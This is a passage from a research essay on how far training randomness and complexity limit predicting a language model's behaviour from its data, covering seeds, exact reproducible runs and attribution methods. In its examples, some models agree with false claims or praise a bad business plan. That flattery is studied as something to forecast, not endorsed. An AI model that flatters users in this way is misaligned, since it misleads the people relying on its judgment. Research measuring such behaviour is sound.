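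The small change in the data therefore had a large effect on the weights, but the models probably stayed in the same low-loss region. The experiment measured only loss, so what the models would write may still have changed. It also used small models, and each new passage required another full training run for every seed. Attribution methods such as MAGIC estimate this kind of effect without a new run for each passage, and researchers can check those estimates directly with exactly repeatable runs.

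### Is randomness or complexity the deeper limit?

One view is that randomness is the deeper limit on explanation. In the invented developer example, nothing in the data can explain why half of the models agree with a false claim much more often than the rest. If the runs were repeatable, we could say that seed 42 produced an honest model and seed 43 a flattering one, but the seed numbers would not explain the difference.

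Even a perfect method can give only the odds of a behaviour if the seed is unknown. This limits only explanations of a single model. Researchers could still explain why the odds are even and what change to the data would shift them.

For test scores, the limit set by randomness also seems fairly small. On the tests listed earlier, even the best forecasts by Liu, Bertsch and colleagues were off by more than scores varied between seeds in Kim and colleagues' study. This suggests that weak methods and incomplete information cause more of the error than chance does. The comparison is rough, because the models were different and Kim and colleagues averaged several tests, and an average varies less than a single test score.

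The opposing view is that complexity and weak methods are a more fundamental limit than randomness, because a fully deterministic model would still be hard to predict. For example, Open-1B's data, code and seed are all public, so training randomness adds no uncertainty for someone who knows them. Yet without running the model or repeating its training, there is no known way to work out from its 400 billion training tokens how often it will praise a bad business plan.

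In terms of the error equation, publishing the seed turns irreducible error into reducible error, but the error doesn't get smaller until someone finds a way to use the seed.

Repeating the training exactly would predict a model's behaviour perfectly, but it takes at least as much compute as the original run, and for an existing model it reveals nothing that testing that model wouldn't. It is more useful for predicting how different training data would have changed the model, since a researcher can remove some documents, keep everything else the same and compare the results. Even then, the result may hold only for that random seed, which is why Speck and Shepard repeated their experiment with eight seeds.

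At present, complexity seems to limit prediction more than randomness does, since developers already know how to remove training randomness and doing so hasn't made behaviour predictable from data. That could change as forecasting methods improve, and it may differ between flattery and test scores. Researchers could test this for flattery by fine-tuning one model on the same data with ten or more seeds and measuring how much its rate of flattery varies. If that variance accounted for most of a forecaster's squared error, better methods could reduce the error only a little without using the seed.
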